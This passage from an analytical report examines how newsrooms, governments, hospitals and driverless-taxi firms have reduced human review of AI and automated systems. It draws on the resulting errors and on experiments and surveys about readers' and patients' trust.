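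Cleveland's *Plain Dealer* uses AI to draft whole articles, then adds a note that its staff reviewed them. Its editor, Chris Quinn, said that taking writing out of reporters' jobs had freed "an extra workday for them each week", according to The Spokesman-Review's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human*. The newsroom has shrunk from about 400 people in the late 1990s to 71. Quinn is arguing for less human writing, which doesn't have to mean less checking. A reporter who gathered the facts is well placed to notice an invented one when reviewing the draft. But a note that staff "reviewed" an article doesn't show who did it or how carefully, and CNET could truthfully have attached the same note to all 77 of its guides.

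McClatchy, which owns the *Miami Herald* and the *Kansas City Star*, uses AI to repackage stories it has already published. Straight Arrow News reported in April 2026 that the company keeps the original reporter's byline even if that reporter had no part in the new version. Unions at those two papers and the *Sacramento Bee* have filed grievances, and some journalists have reportedly withheld their bylines in protest. A reporter whose name appears on a rewritten story could take the blame for an error they had no chance to fix, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

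One AI-assisted writer now produces most of the stories on Quartz, a business news site, sometimes more than 50 a day, according to *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026). The site's policy is to use AI "always with human editorial oversight". In an eight-hour day, 50 stories leave less than ten minutes for each, including choosing a subject and publishing. That might be enough time to check a short summary of one press release, but probably not a story with several sources, so oversight could easily become token.

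Some newer outlets have handed most of their work to AI agents. In October, Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* that newsrooms in Canada, Croatia, Italy and the United States use agents to report, write and edit, with varying amounts of human review. Ryan Merket, who founded the American site RuntimeWire in May, gave its agents the transcript of a talk at Black Hat, a computer security conference. RuntimeWire published a story about six minutes later, ahead of *WIRED* and the major newspapers. A 40-minute talk runs to about 6,000 words, which takes most people more than 20 minutes to read. If the talk was that long, only someone who already knew its contents could have checked the story against the full transcript in six minutes.

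Established newspapers make mistakes with AI too. *AI in journalism*, a running list kept by Tobitt (2026), includes a false quotation attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre in the *New York Times*. AP's earnings templates could not have produced that kind of error, because they only insert figures into approved sentences. An editor can catch a false quotation by checking it against the original speech or interview, but not by checking that the story makes sense.

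### Whether publishers will keep paying for review

Reviewers who rarely change anything are an obvious target for cuts. In *How long will humans remain in the loop?*, a column for the trade magazine *InPublishing*, Evelegh worries that publishers will stop paying people who approve most AI-written stories with little scrutiny. Evelegh cites a reported takeover plan for the British newspaper group Reach that would cut 850 editorial jobs and rely more on "automated content gathering". People might then mainly help design the AI system instead of deciding whether to publish its stories. Evelegh doesn't welcome this and still regards human writing as the gold standard.

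The prediction is plausible, since AP stopped checking most earnings stories after three months. But AP could move its people to the design stage because the design determined nearly every sentence. A publisher that does the same with a language model saves as much money but loses more protection against errors. The number of changes reviewers make is also a poor measure of whether reviewers are needed. CNET's editors left errors in more than half of its guides, so a manager who judged the drafts by the editors' corrections would have thought them much better than they were.

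In financial news, the argument for fewer checks is speed. Reginald Chua, an executive editor at Thomson Reuters, told Columbia Journalism Review, "You can't compete if you don't automate." Traders want a company's results within moments and, according to Diakopoulos, will accept some risk of error to get them that fast. Reuters still has two or three layers of backup for its automation, sometimes including a person. The argument is weaker for ordinary news, since few readers of a story about a security conference would be worse off if it appeared half an hour later.

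In *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?*, an essay for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, Stenbom Swedling doubts that having a human in the loop can work at scale, because oversight "does not scale with system complexity" and at some point the reviewer has no real control and is there to take the blame. Stenbom Swedling imagines two ways to cover company earnings with AI agents. In one, the agents write and distribute everything, and journalists are mainly there to be liable for mistakes. In the other, the agents write basic reports and flag unusual patterns, while reporters interview people and work out what the results mean.

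The second version resembles AP's 2014 promise that reporters would spend less time on routine summaries and more on interpreting the numbers. AP later estimated that automation had freed about 20% of the time its staff had spent on earnings reports. But the essay doesn't specify who, if anyone, would check the agents' basic reports. Giving journalists better work doesn't make those reports more accurate, and if language models write them, someone would still need to audit a sample.

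Personalised news would make human review difficult. If software writes a different version of a story for each of 10,000 readers, an editor can't approve them all, and checking a sample would miss most of the mistakes. Newsrooms would also lose some of the help they now get from the public. Outsiders spotted the errors at CNET and Gannett in articles that anyone could read and share. A false sentence in a personalised story might have only one reader, who would have no other version to compare it with.

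## How readers judge news made with and without human review

A reader can find nothing wrong with a story and still distrust the outlet that published it. Experiments on AI-written news have measured both judgments, and the results for the two often differ. A publisher that plans to stop checking its stories also needs to know whether readers care about the checking. There is much less evidence on this, because most experiments compare AI-written stories with journalists' stories and leave out AI-written stories that a journalist has checked.

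### Ratings of the text

People who don't know where an article came from seem to rate articles by AI about as highly as articles by journalists. In *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality*, Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2025) had 599 people in German-speaking Switzerland rate short excerpts of political news. One group read stories from SRF, the public broadcaster, and another read versions that ChatGPT had rewritten. A third read new articles that ChatGPT wrote from only the original headline and opening summary. On a scale from 1 to 5, average credibility was 3.39 for the SRF stories, 3.37 for the rewritten ones and 3.38 for the new ones.

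Readers found the new articles as credible as the originals, even though ChatGPT may have invented some of the details. It didn't have the rest of SRF's reporting, so it had to get any further details elsewhere. Readers saw at most 150 words of each article and had no easy way to check it. Good ratings are evidence that a text reads like news, but not that it is accurate, so an outlet can't use them to decide when to stop checking.

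Participants then learned how the articles had been written. Those who had read AI versions were more willing to continue reading than those who had read SRF's, perhaps out of curiosity, but they were no more willing to read AI-generated news in the future.

Older research on automated stories had mixed results. Gilardi and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated automated news as less biased than journalists' work, though the advantage shrank once they knew that software had written it. Nanz, Binder and Matthes (2025), in *AI in the Newsroom*, however, cite a meta-analysis of twelve studies which found that people thought texts were more credible, more readable and better written when the label named a human author. Most of this work used sports or finance stories from before ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to how people react to political news from a language model.

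### Trust in the outlet

Learning that an outlet uses AI can make people trust it less even if they have no complaint about the story. Toff and Simon (2023), in *Or they could just not use it?*, showed each of 1,483 Americans one of three articles written automatically by software from HeyWire AI, a California company. The articles were about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries and the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden, and all were attributed to an invented outlet, Intelligent Press. Some readers, chosen at random, also saw a label disclosing that the outlet had used AI to generate the article.

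On a scale from 0 to 10, readers rated the outlet's trustworthiness at 5.9 without the label and 5.5 with it, a gap of a little under 0.2 standard deviations. If we picked one reader from each group at random, the one who hadn't seen the label would be more trusting about 55% of the time. Ratings of the article's accuracy and fairness differed by 0.05 standard deviations or less, which could easily be chance.

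These results are compatible because the accuracy question was about one article and the trust question was about the organisation. A reader can think a story about *Barbie* is accurate and still doubt a publisher that leaves its reporting to software.

The label most affected people who already trusted the news, and it had no effect on those who didn't trust it at all. It lowered trust only among readers who knew more about how journalists work. This should worry established newspapers, whose subscribers probably resemble the people who reacted most.

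Nanz and colleagues found a larger gap in Germany. In October 2023 they told 1,261 people about two online news outlets, one covering politics and the other entertainment, that would supposedly launch the following week. Some participants read that trained journalists created the articles, and the rest read that generative AI did. Trust averaged 4.29 out of 7 for the journalists' outlets and 3.87 for the AI outlets, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. The gap was wider for politics than for entertainment, and wider among people who already thought that generative AI produces false information.

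The gap was probably larger partly because the German participants had no article to judge, only a description of who or what wrote the news. The comparison was also starker, because the Americans in the unlabelled group read nothing about how the outlet produced its stories, while the Germans in the equivalent group read about "trained journalists".

Participants also said they were less likely to use the AI outlets if they had to watch a 15-second advert every day or see banners beside the articles, a difference of 0.27 standard deviations. A low score could mean that they didn't want to use the outlet even without adverts. Willingness to pay hardly differed, but it averaged only about 2.5 out of 7, so it had little room to fall. Since nobody watched an advert or bought anything, the experiment gives only a rough idea of how much revenue an outlet might lose.

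Disclosing AI use doesn't always reduce trust. Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, gave about 180 Americans political articles that a language model had rewritten. Disclosing the rewriting modestly improved ratings of trustworthiness, but the disclosure came with the original article, so participants could see what the model had changed.

Being able to check the sources may have mattered to readers in the American label experiment too. Toff and Simon gave some readers a list of the news reports behind each article, and the AI label reduced trust mainly when that list was missing. An outlet can publish its sources even if no editor reads the story, so some of the reassurance readers want may not require human review. But few readers will follow the links, and a list of sources doesn't prove that the article reports them correctly.

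### Telling readers that a person checked

None of these experiments compared unchecked AI stories with AI stories that a person had reviewed, but there is some reason to expect a difference. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, describe earlier research in which people thought headlines labelled "AI-generated" were less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. The earlier researchers suggested that people took the label to mean no human had supervised the text. If so, a note about human review could correct a false impression. Aoki found that assuring people that humans were still in the loop increased their trust in AI-assisted care plans.

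Prajod and colleagues tested notes saying that a person had reviewed an article, but only alongside other information. They recruited 40 people and analysed results from the 34 who had noticed the disclosures in every session. Each participant first read four articles with no disclosure, then two more sets of four with disclosures. Sixteen people saw a single line about the use of AI. The other 18 saw a paragraph that described what the AI had done, gave an address for reporting errors and confirmed that a person had reviewed the article.

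| | No disclosure | One line about AI | Detailed, including human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article, out of 15 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Trust in the outlet, out of 15 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Share of articles whose source people checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Share of sessions after which people chose to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Promising human review didn't raise trust above the level with no disclosure. Trust in the articles fell only for lifestyle stories, and trust in the outlet was the same as with no disclosure. Subscriptions dropped most clearly, with only 4 of 18 people choosing to subscribe when the detailed note described heavy use of AI, compared with 17 of 34 with no note.

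These results don't show that readers dislike human review, because the detailed note also said much more about the AI, including that it had drafted "substantial portions of the content". A reader might have welcomed the editor but disliked the drafting. The session with no disclosure always came first, so people may also have become more critical or tired as the hour went on. Comparing the two kinds of note avoids this ordering problem, since both came in the later sessions. People chose to subscribe after 14 of 32 sessions with the short note and 10 of 36 with the detailed one, but with so few people the gap could easily be chance.

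In interviews, 22 of the 34 participants said they preferred the detailed note. Participants criticised the single line for leaving out information they considered important, such as an assurance that a human had approved the article. People may want this information and still be put off by what comes with it.

To isolate the effect of review, researchers could give all readers the same description of the AI's role and add one sentence about an editor's check for half of them. If that sentence changed trust by 0.1 standard deviations, they would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

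In a 2026 study, Seungahn Nah, Fanjue Liu and Mo Chen surveyed more than 1,200 Americans and found that people considered articles by AI and journalists together more trustworthy than articles by AI alone, according to the University of Florida's *The impact of generative AI on perceived trust in news media* (2026). But a journalist who helps write an article does more than review it, so a publisher can't assume that readers would give the same credit to an editor who spent five minutes approving a finished draft.

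Human review can also make readers like the news more by improving it. Toff and Simon cite research on short news videos in which people liked automated videos as much as human-made ones, but only if a person had edited the automated ones. An outlet that stopped editing would lose this benefit, even if readers never knew there had been an editor.

### What people say they are comfortable with

Surveys have addressed human oversight more directly than most experiments have. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. The institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) added Australia, Finland and Norway. ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026) reported that YouGov questioned 18,921 people in August and September for the later survey.

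| How the news is made | Comfortable, 2025 (six countries) | Comfortable, 2026 (nine countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely by AI | 12% | 12% |
| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% | 19% |
| Mostly by a journalist, with some help from AI | 43% | 45% |
| Entirely by a journalist | 62% | 67% |

People prefer AI news with human oversight to AI news without it, but only slightly. In 2026, the gap between news made entirely by AI and news made entirely by journalists was 55 points. Adding human oversight to AI's work narrowed the gap by only 7 points, and putting a journalist in charge of the writing narrowed it by another 26. Most people seem to want a human author and to find a human checker a poor substitute.

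An outlet that already publishes AI stories with human oversight may therefore have seen most of the possible drop in readers' comfort. If it ended the oversight, the share of people comfortable with its stories might fall from 19% to 12%. Losing more than a third of the people who were comfortable could still be serious for a publisher that depends on them. These answers are about news in general, though, and people may be more or less forgiving of a newspaper they know.

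The two columns cover different sets of countries, so they don't show a trend. In the six countries surveyed every year, the share of people comfortable with news made entirely by journalists rose from 58% in 2024 to 62% in 2025 and 64% in 2026. The share comfortable with news made entirely by AI stayed between 12% and 14%. Over the same period, the share of people in those countries who use generative AI each week rose from 18% to 51%.

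Nearly three times as many people now use AI every week, but comfort with news made only by AI has hardly changed. This is evidence against the idea that people will accept unreviewed AI news once they get used to AI. It isn't conclusive, because the surveys sampled different people each year and using a chatbot isn't the same as reading a newspaper's automated stories.

Expectations have been stable too. The Reuters Institute subtracted the share of people who thought AI would make news less trustworthy from the share who thought it would make news more trustworthy, and got −19 points in 2025. Santamato (2026), in *El uso de la IA para acceder a las noticias está creciendo*, reports −17 for the same six countries in 2026. The Institute doesn't treat differences of two points or less as meaningful. In both years, people expected AI to make news cheaper and more up to date but, on balance,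 less trustworthy.

ECO reports that younger people were more comfortable with news made entirely by AI (22% of those aged 18 to 24, compared with 7% of those over 55). In both age groups, 68% were comfortable with news made entirely by journalists. People who trust the news were more comfortable than those who distrust it with every way of making it. Their comfort also dropped more when journalists were not involved, from 58% for news made by journalists with some AI help to 16% for news made entirely by AI. Among people who distrust the news, it dropped from 31% to 7%.

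Some people who tell a pollster they dislike unreviewed news may well read it if it is quick and useful. In the same six countries, 9% used AI systems to get news each week in 2026, up from 3% in 2024. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that 72% of people who used AI for news across the nine countries trusted the answers, although no editor checks a chatbot's reply before the user sees it. These users chose AI, so they are hardly typical. They used it mainly for convenience, and only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources.

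### Simon's objection to relying on a human in the loop

Felix Simon, a Reuters Institute researcher who worked on both the American label experiment and the 2026 survey, argues in *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media* that human review can't secure the public's trust by itself. The review has to be careful, because editors may approve AI's work when they are tired or short of time. Readers must also know about the review and believe in it. And if a person has to approve everything, the newsroom loses much of the speed and scale that made AI attractive.

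Survey evidence on what readers believe supports Simon. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, only 33% of respondents thought that journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it, a share that had changed little since 2024. The figure was 44% in Argentina and 25% in the UK. Among people who strongly trusted the news, 57% thought such checks were routine, compared with 19% of those who strongly distrusted it. Distrustful readers are therefore the least likely to believe a publisher's promise to check AI output, so the promise is a weak way to win them over.

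Many readers won't notice a note about human review. In 2026, only 24% of respondents recalled seeing any label about AI-made content in the past week, according to Simon. In a laboratory study, six of the 40 participants missed or skipped at least one disclosure, even though researchers had told them to read the disclosures. Suppose a quarter of an outlet's readers notice a note about human review and a third of those believe it. The note can then reassure about 8% of readers. If it raised their trust by 0.36 standard deviations, as much as the gap between AI and journalists in Germany, average trust across all readers would rise by 0.03 standard deviations.

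Some people assume that editors check everything, whether or not a note says so. An outlet with a good reputation may therefore get credit for reviewing its stories even if it never mentions the review. It could also keep that credit after it stops reviewing them, since readers who never knew exactly what editors did won't notice the change.

A publisher can try to make the check more believable. Simon describes how the German tabloid *Express* publishes its AI-assisted articles under the invented byline Klara Indernach, whose initials are the German abbreviation for artificial intelligence. A note under each article states that the editorial team has edited and checked it, and names the editor responsible. A named editor has more reason to check properly, and readers know whom to blame if the story is wrong. None of these experiments tested whether such a note makes readers trust the story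 more.

Simon's point about scale is strongest when checking takes nearly as long as writing. If a reporter needs an hour to write a story and an editor needs 15 minutes to check an AI draft, the same working time produces four times as many stories, so full review limits the gain but doesn't eliminate it. Review becomes a bigger obstacle if the publisher wants 50 times as many stories, or if the editor has to trace every claim to its source.

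Reviewing only a sample of stories would give editors less to read, but the check would be harder to explain to readers. If editors read one AI story in ten, a newspaper can't promise that an editor approved the one on the screen. It could say that editors check 10% of its automated stories, and it could publish the error rate. This might reassure readers who understand sampling, but it might mainly alert others to the 90% that nobody checked. The experiments on labels didn't test this kind of disclosure. Their labels described how one article or a whole outlet's news was made and never mentioned a sample.

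### What happens to readers' trust when review ends

A publisher that stops reviewing AI stories doesn't automatically lose readers' trust. The experiments suggest readers will rate the text about the same if it reads well and contains no obvious errors. They may not learn about the change. If the publisher tells them, the best available estimate of the loss of trust is the small gap in the surveys between AI news with and without oversight.

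Most of the loss of trust in the experiments came from revealing that AI wrote the news. A newspaper that has always clearly labeled its AI stories may already have lost that trust, so ending human review could reduce it only a little further. A newspaper that has never mentioned AI could lose much more if it announced at the same time that AI writes its stories and that no one reviews them. The results from Germany and the US are therefore a poor estimate of how much trust is lost by removing a reviewer, and they probably overstate the loss for outlets that are already open about using AI.

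Loyal readers are the main reason to be cautious about removing human review. They are the most likely to believe that editors check AI's work, and people like them lost the most trust when they saw an AI label. Removing review would make that belief false, but many distrustful readers never held it. An outlet could lose subscribers even if a national poll showed little change, because the poll would include people who never trusted the outlet.

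Over 80% of the participants in Toff and Simon's experiment wanted news organisations to tell them when they use AI, but labelling its use made the outlet less trusted. An outlet that discloses a reduction in human review may therefore be trusted less than one that keeps quiet, at least until somebody exposes the second one. Readers who find out can then object to the concealment as well as the reduced review. ECO reports that pessimism about AI in news and other fields is associated mainly with a belief that organisations are not honest about how they use it.

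These studies cannot show whether removing human review early makes trust harder to build later. Most of the experiments recorded a reaction to one or two articles or descriptions, and the outlets were usually invented. Readers have no history with Intelligent Press or Daily Scoop, so they have no loyalty to soften a bad impression and don't feel betrayed when the outlet changes. The longest experiment lasted about an hour. The Reuters Institute's surveys cover three years, but they use new respondents each time and don't track what any particular newsroom does. None of these studies followed the same readers while an outlet reduced human review.

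A newspaper could run that study on its own subscribers without misleading anyone. While editors still checked every AI story, it could show a random half of subscribers a note about the check and compare how many in each half renewed. Because both halves would get the same stories, the comparison would measure the effect of telling readers about the review. The newspaper could then end review in some sections before others, tell readers when it did so, and track renewals and corrections for a year. If subscribers who had seen the note left in larger numbers after the check ended, advertising the review would have made it harder to end.

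## Staged and sudden withdrawal in public benefits, medicine, driverless taxis and software

People who lose a job in Michigan can claim unemployment benefits from only one state agency, so they can't leave if they stop trusting it, as a newspaper reader can by cancelling a subscription. Mistakes in these decisions also last longer than mistakes in a sports report. Some of the people Michigan's software wrongly accused of fraud waited nearly nine years for a settlement. Governments, hospitals and companies have withdrawn human review from decisions this important, some in steps and some almost at once. They usually counted the errors afterwards, but few measured trust.

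### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan had strong reasons to save money. Unemployment peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 crisis, and the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The agency bought MiDAS, a $52 million computer system. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) describes it as designed to flag fraud and remove human review from the claims process.

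From 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, MiDAS could decide by itself that a claimant had committed fraud. It also reviewed old claims, some from as early as 2007. According to a September 2014 report quoted in Government Technology, these old cases were harder to handle, partly because staff were working with data converted from an earlier system.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in this period. When the state rechecked some of them, it found the system had been wrong 93% of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency has acknowledged that it falsely accused about 20,000 people while the software ran without human oversight.

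Fraud findings with some human involvement were more reliable but still very poor. Staff had taken part in about 28,000 of the cases the computer identified. By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had rechecked 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

The gap between 93% and 47.5% is not a fair measure of what the staff contributed, because nobody assigned cases to them at random. If both groups had started with 93 false accusations in every 100 and staff had kept all seven true ones, they would have had to reject about 87 of the false ones to bring the share of wrong findings down to 47.5%. It's hard to believe that people who caught so many mistakes would also have let thousands through, so the two groups of cases probably differed from the start.

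Staff also used some of the same bad methods as the software. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wage reports. A worker who earned everything in the first half of a quarter and claimed benefits in the second half could appear to have been paid throughout. An official who trusted the average would have made the same mistake as the software.

Even a short period of careful review would have exposed the problem. About 232 of a first batch of 250 automated findings would have been wrong, and a reviewer who noticed only one in ten of those mistakes would still have found about 23.

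In August 2015 the agency went back to having trained staff make every fraud finding. In January 2017 a federal judge ordered it to stop collecting money from people accused of fraud through its automated system, MiDAS, until staff had reviewed each case, according to the Associated Press (2017). A separate lawsuit alleged that the agency had sent its questions to online accounts that claimants never checked, so they had no chance to answer. The state later awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, Bridge Michigan reported.

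The agency's reviews counted reversals but didn't record what claimants thought of the agency. The lawsuits are evidence of harm and anger, but they can't show how many people stopped trusting the agency or for how long. The number of claims wouldn't show this either, because unemployed people had to keep using the agency whether or not they trusted it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a similar averaging method on a much larger scale. Before the scheme, officials at the Department of Human Services investigated differences between the income welfare recipients had declared and the income in tax records, often by asking employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, software compared the figures and sent people a notice asking them to explain the difference.

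The software spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The software would average this to A$1,000 a fortnight and treat the person as having hidden that amount in each of the 13 fortnights when they had correctly declared no income. They owed a debt unless they could find old payslips to prove otherwise.

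The government removed people from the process partly so that the department could raise as many debts in a week as it usually did in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*. LSJ, an Australian law journal, reports that by Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week.

The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to demand evidence, reported in July 2023. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission as calling "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm. The commission also recommended a national body to monitor and audit automated decisions in government.

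The Commission found that the scheme had "undermined trust in government and confidence in the social security system" (quoted by the Australian Academy of the Humanities). One person affected by the scheme had earlier asked a Senate committee, "How do you trust a system that treats you like that?" (reproduced by Barnold Law, 2022).

The Commission relied on hearings and documents and did not compare surveys from before and after the scheme, so its finding is strong evidence about the people who testified but weaker evidence about the country. The finding also cannot separate the effect of removing human review from the effects of the scheme's other failures. The debts were unlawful, people had to disprove them, and the government defended them for years. Any one of these could have destroyed trust even if an official had signed every notice.

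In its response, the Australian Government promised to put humans "back at the centre" of services and linked this to building trust. This policy statement doesn't show that bringing people back worked.

Robodebt was also more gradual than it looks. It began as a pilot in 2015 and grew through later budgets, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. But it expanded despite mounting evidence that the debts were inaccurate, so the scheme had stages but no condition for moving from one to the next. Having someone check the notices might not have helped either, because a reviewer who only confirmed that the software had averaged the income correctly would have found almost nothing wrong.

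### Screening mammograms

An organisation can learn more when it keeps full review for a comparison group, as a Swedish breast screening trial did. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported screening.

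In the trial's AI group, software scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The trial withdrew the second reader for most women, but a radiologist still read every mammogram.

Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading work, which would reduce the usual 2,000 or so readings per 1,000 women to about 1,120.

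The main risk was that one reader would miss cancers that two would have caught, which would tend to appear between screening rounds as interval cancers. These occurred in 1.55 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). With about 53,000 women in each group, the difference is about 11 women, which could easily be chance. But the trial met its goal, which was only to show that the AI group did not do meaningfully worse.

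epocrates, a reference service for doctors, concluded that single reading with AI may be a viable alternative to double reading. That goes a little too far, because the women at highest risk still had two readers. The radiologists could also see what the software had found. The trial tested this whole arrangement, so it doesn't show what would happen if a hospital dropped the second reader for everyone, or if it let the software clear low-risk women with no reader at all.

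The trial couldn't show whether women would trust screening less with one reader, because they didn't know which kind of reading they had received. This single-blinding made the comparison of cancers fairer.

### The NHS skin-lesion tool

DERM, software made by the British company Skin Analytics, classifies close-up photographs of moles and other skin lesions. When hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) began using it, dermatologists reviewed the lesions it classed as harmless. Some hospitals later ended that review and discharged patients based on the software's result. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses treatments for the NHS, conditionally recommended DERM for three years while hospitals gather more evidence.

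A dermatologist who rechecks lesions that DERM has classed as harmless will see very few cancers. Suppose two of 1,000 such lesions are cancerous. A dermatologist who reviewed them all might catch one of the two but call back 30 patients who had nothing wrong with them. The review is worth having only if a missed cancer is more than 30 times as bad as a needless appointment, as many patients would say it is for melanoma.

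Ending the second read also makes errors harder to count. Discharged patients don't usually have a biopsy, so a missed cancer is found only if the patient seeks care again, perhaps months later at a different clinic. A hospital could keep second-reading a random sample, but with two cancers in 1,000 lesions, a 10% sample would usually contain none. Linking discharged patients' records to cancer registries would be slower but would find more of the mistakes.

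### How Utah's pilot has gone

Utah set out its stages in advance, but the pilot has hardly moved through them. People made 2,317 renewal requests from January to September 2026, and the software completed fewer than 600, according to company data that Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites from an investigation published by the radio station KUER. That share is well below the 72% of cases in which the software recommended renewal during the first five months, probably because many people started requests that never reached a decision.

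Sources differ on the requirement for leaving the first phase. The agreement sets it at 250 patients, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, gives the same figure. But Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the system had to renew at least 250 prescriptions in each of nine drug classes. Officials may apply this per-class rule in practice, which would help explain the slow progress.

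Nine classes with 250 renewals each make 2,250 renewals. At a rate of fewer than 600 in nine months, reaching that total would take almost three years, even if patients asked for every class equally often, and the original agreement was for 12 months.

A rule for each drug class gives better evidence, but few patients will need some of the drugs, so one rarely prescribed class could keep doctors checking every renewal in the other eight. Officials could avoid this by letting each class advance separately.

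In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the software over safety concerns. If all 13 came from the fewer than 600 completed renewals, that is more than 2%. The company says it has had no adverse events. In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the disagreements reported by then as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". It also said that outside testers had found weaknesses that someone trying to fool the system might exploit.

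The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, says that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This is a sensible benchmark, because doctors often differ on whether a patient needs a blood test first. However, the second physician judged disputed cases from the information the software had gathered. If that information left out an abnormal test result, both doctors could wrongly approve the renewal. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, say public documents don't show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes, and that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

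In response to criticism, the state has dropped two drugs from the pilot's list, asked for clearer terms on liability and recruited ten volunteer clinicians to review the company's data. It has also set stricter conditions for some newer pilots. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, must agree with physicians on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. August AI, which would renew drugs for long-term conditions, needs written approval before it reduces human oversight, HealthDay reported.

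Legion's thresholds allow at most four disagreements in the first batch and nine in the second. If doctors would disagree with 3% of its decisions, the software would still have about a 13% chance of passing the first test. It would almost certainly fail the second, but by then patients would have received prescriptions before a doctor saw them. Legion's thresholds are still the clearest numerical conditions in any of Utah's plans, and on the figures so far, Doctronic would probably miss the first threshold.

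Nobody has published a measure of patients' trust, and the state says it is leaving most measures of benefit to later phases. The clearest reaction has come from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which argued in a letter that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient. That objection would still apply if the software matched doctors on paper. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told a meeting, "I'm just very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths," according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

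The state told KUER that the board's concerns appeared to rest on "misperceptions", and later set up a joint working group with the board. Doctors were still checking every renewal during the dispute, so Utah lost the board's trust before it had withdrawn any review.

### Driverless taxis

A safety driver oversees a self-driving taxi from inside the car and can take over. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, started carrying the public without safety drivers in the Phoenix area in October 2020, after more than a decade of development. It has since expanded city by city, usually testing with a person behind the wheel first. Staff still help stuck cars remotely.

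Waymo has published the most evidence about what happened next. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo employees led the study, which compared the cars with ordinary drivers, not with Waymo cars that have a safety driver. It therefore supports using the cars but doesn't show whether removing the safety driver made them safer or more dangerous.

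Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. A safety driver would probably have braked.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost its driverless service within weeks of one crash. In August 2023 California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

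California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The state said, among other reasons, that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Officials said the company hadn't initially shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged her. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide and brought some back in 2024 with people behind the wheel. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December. Cruise had received its permits in stages that regulators could reverse, but it could not easily regain their confidence in what it told them.

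Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and began offering some rides without one in January 2026. Elon Musk, its chief executive, had publicly aimed to remove these monitors from much of Austin by the end of 2025, a target based on a date rather than a number of safe miles. Tesla had also driven far fewer unsupervised miles than Waymo, and it withheld descriptions of its early crashes from public federal records. Outsiders therefore had little basis for judging whether it was ready to remove the monitors.

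The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car.

| AAA survey | Share afraid |
|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| Early 2022 | 55% |
| Early 2023 | 68% |
| Early 2024 | 66% |
| Early 2025 | 61% |

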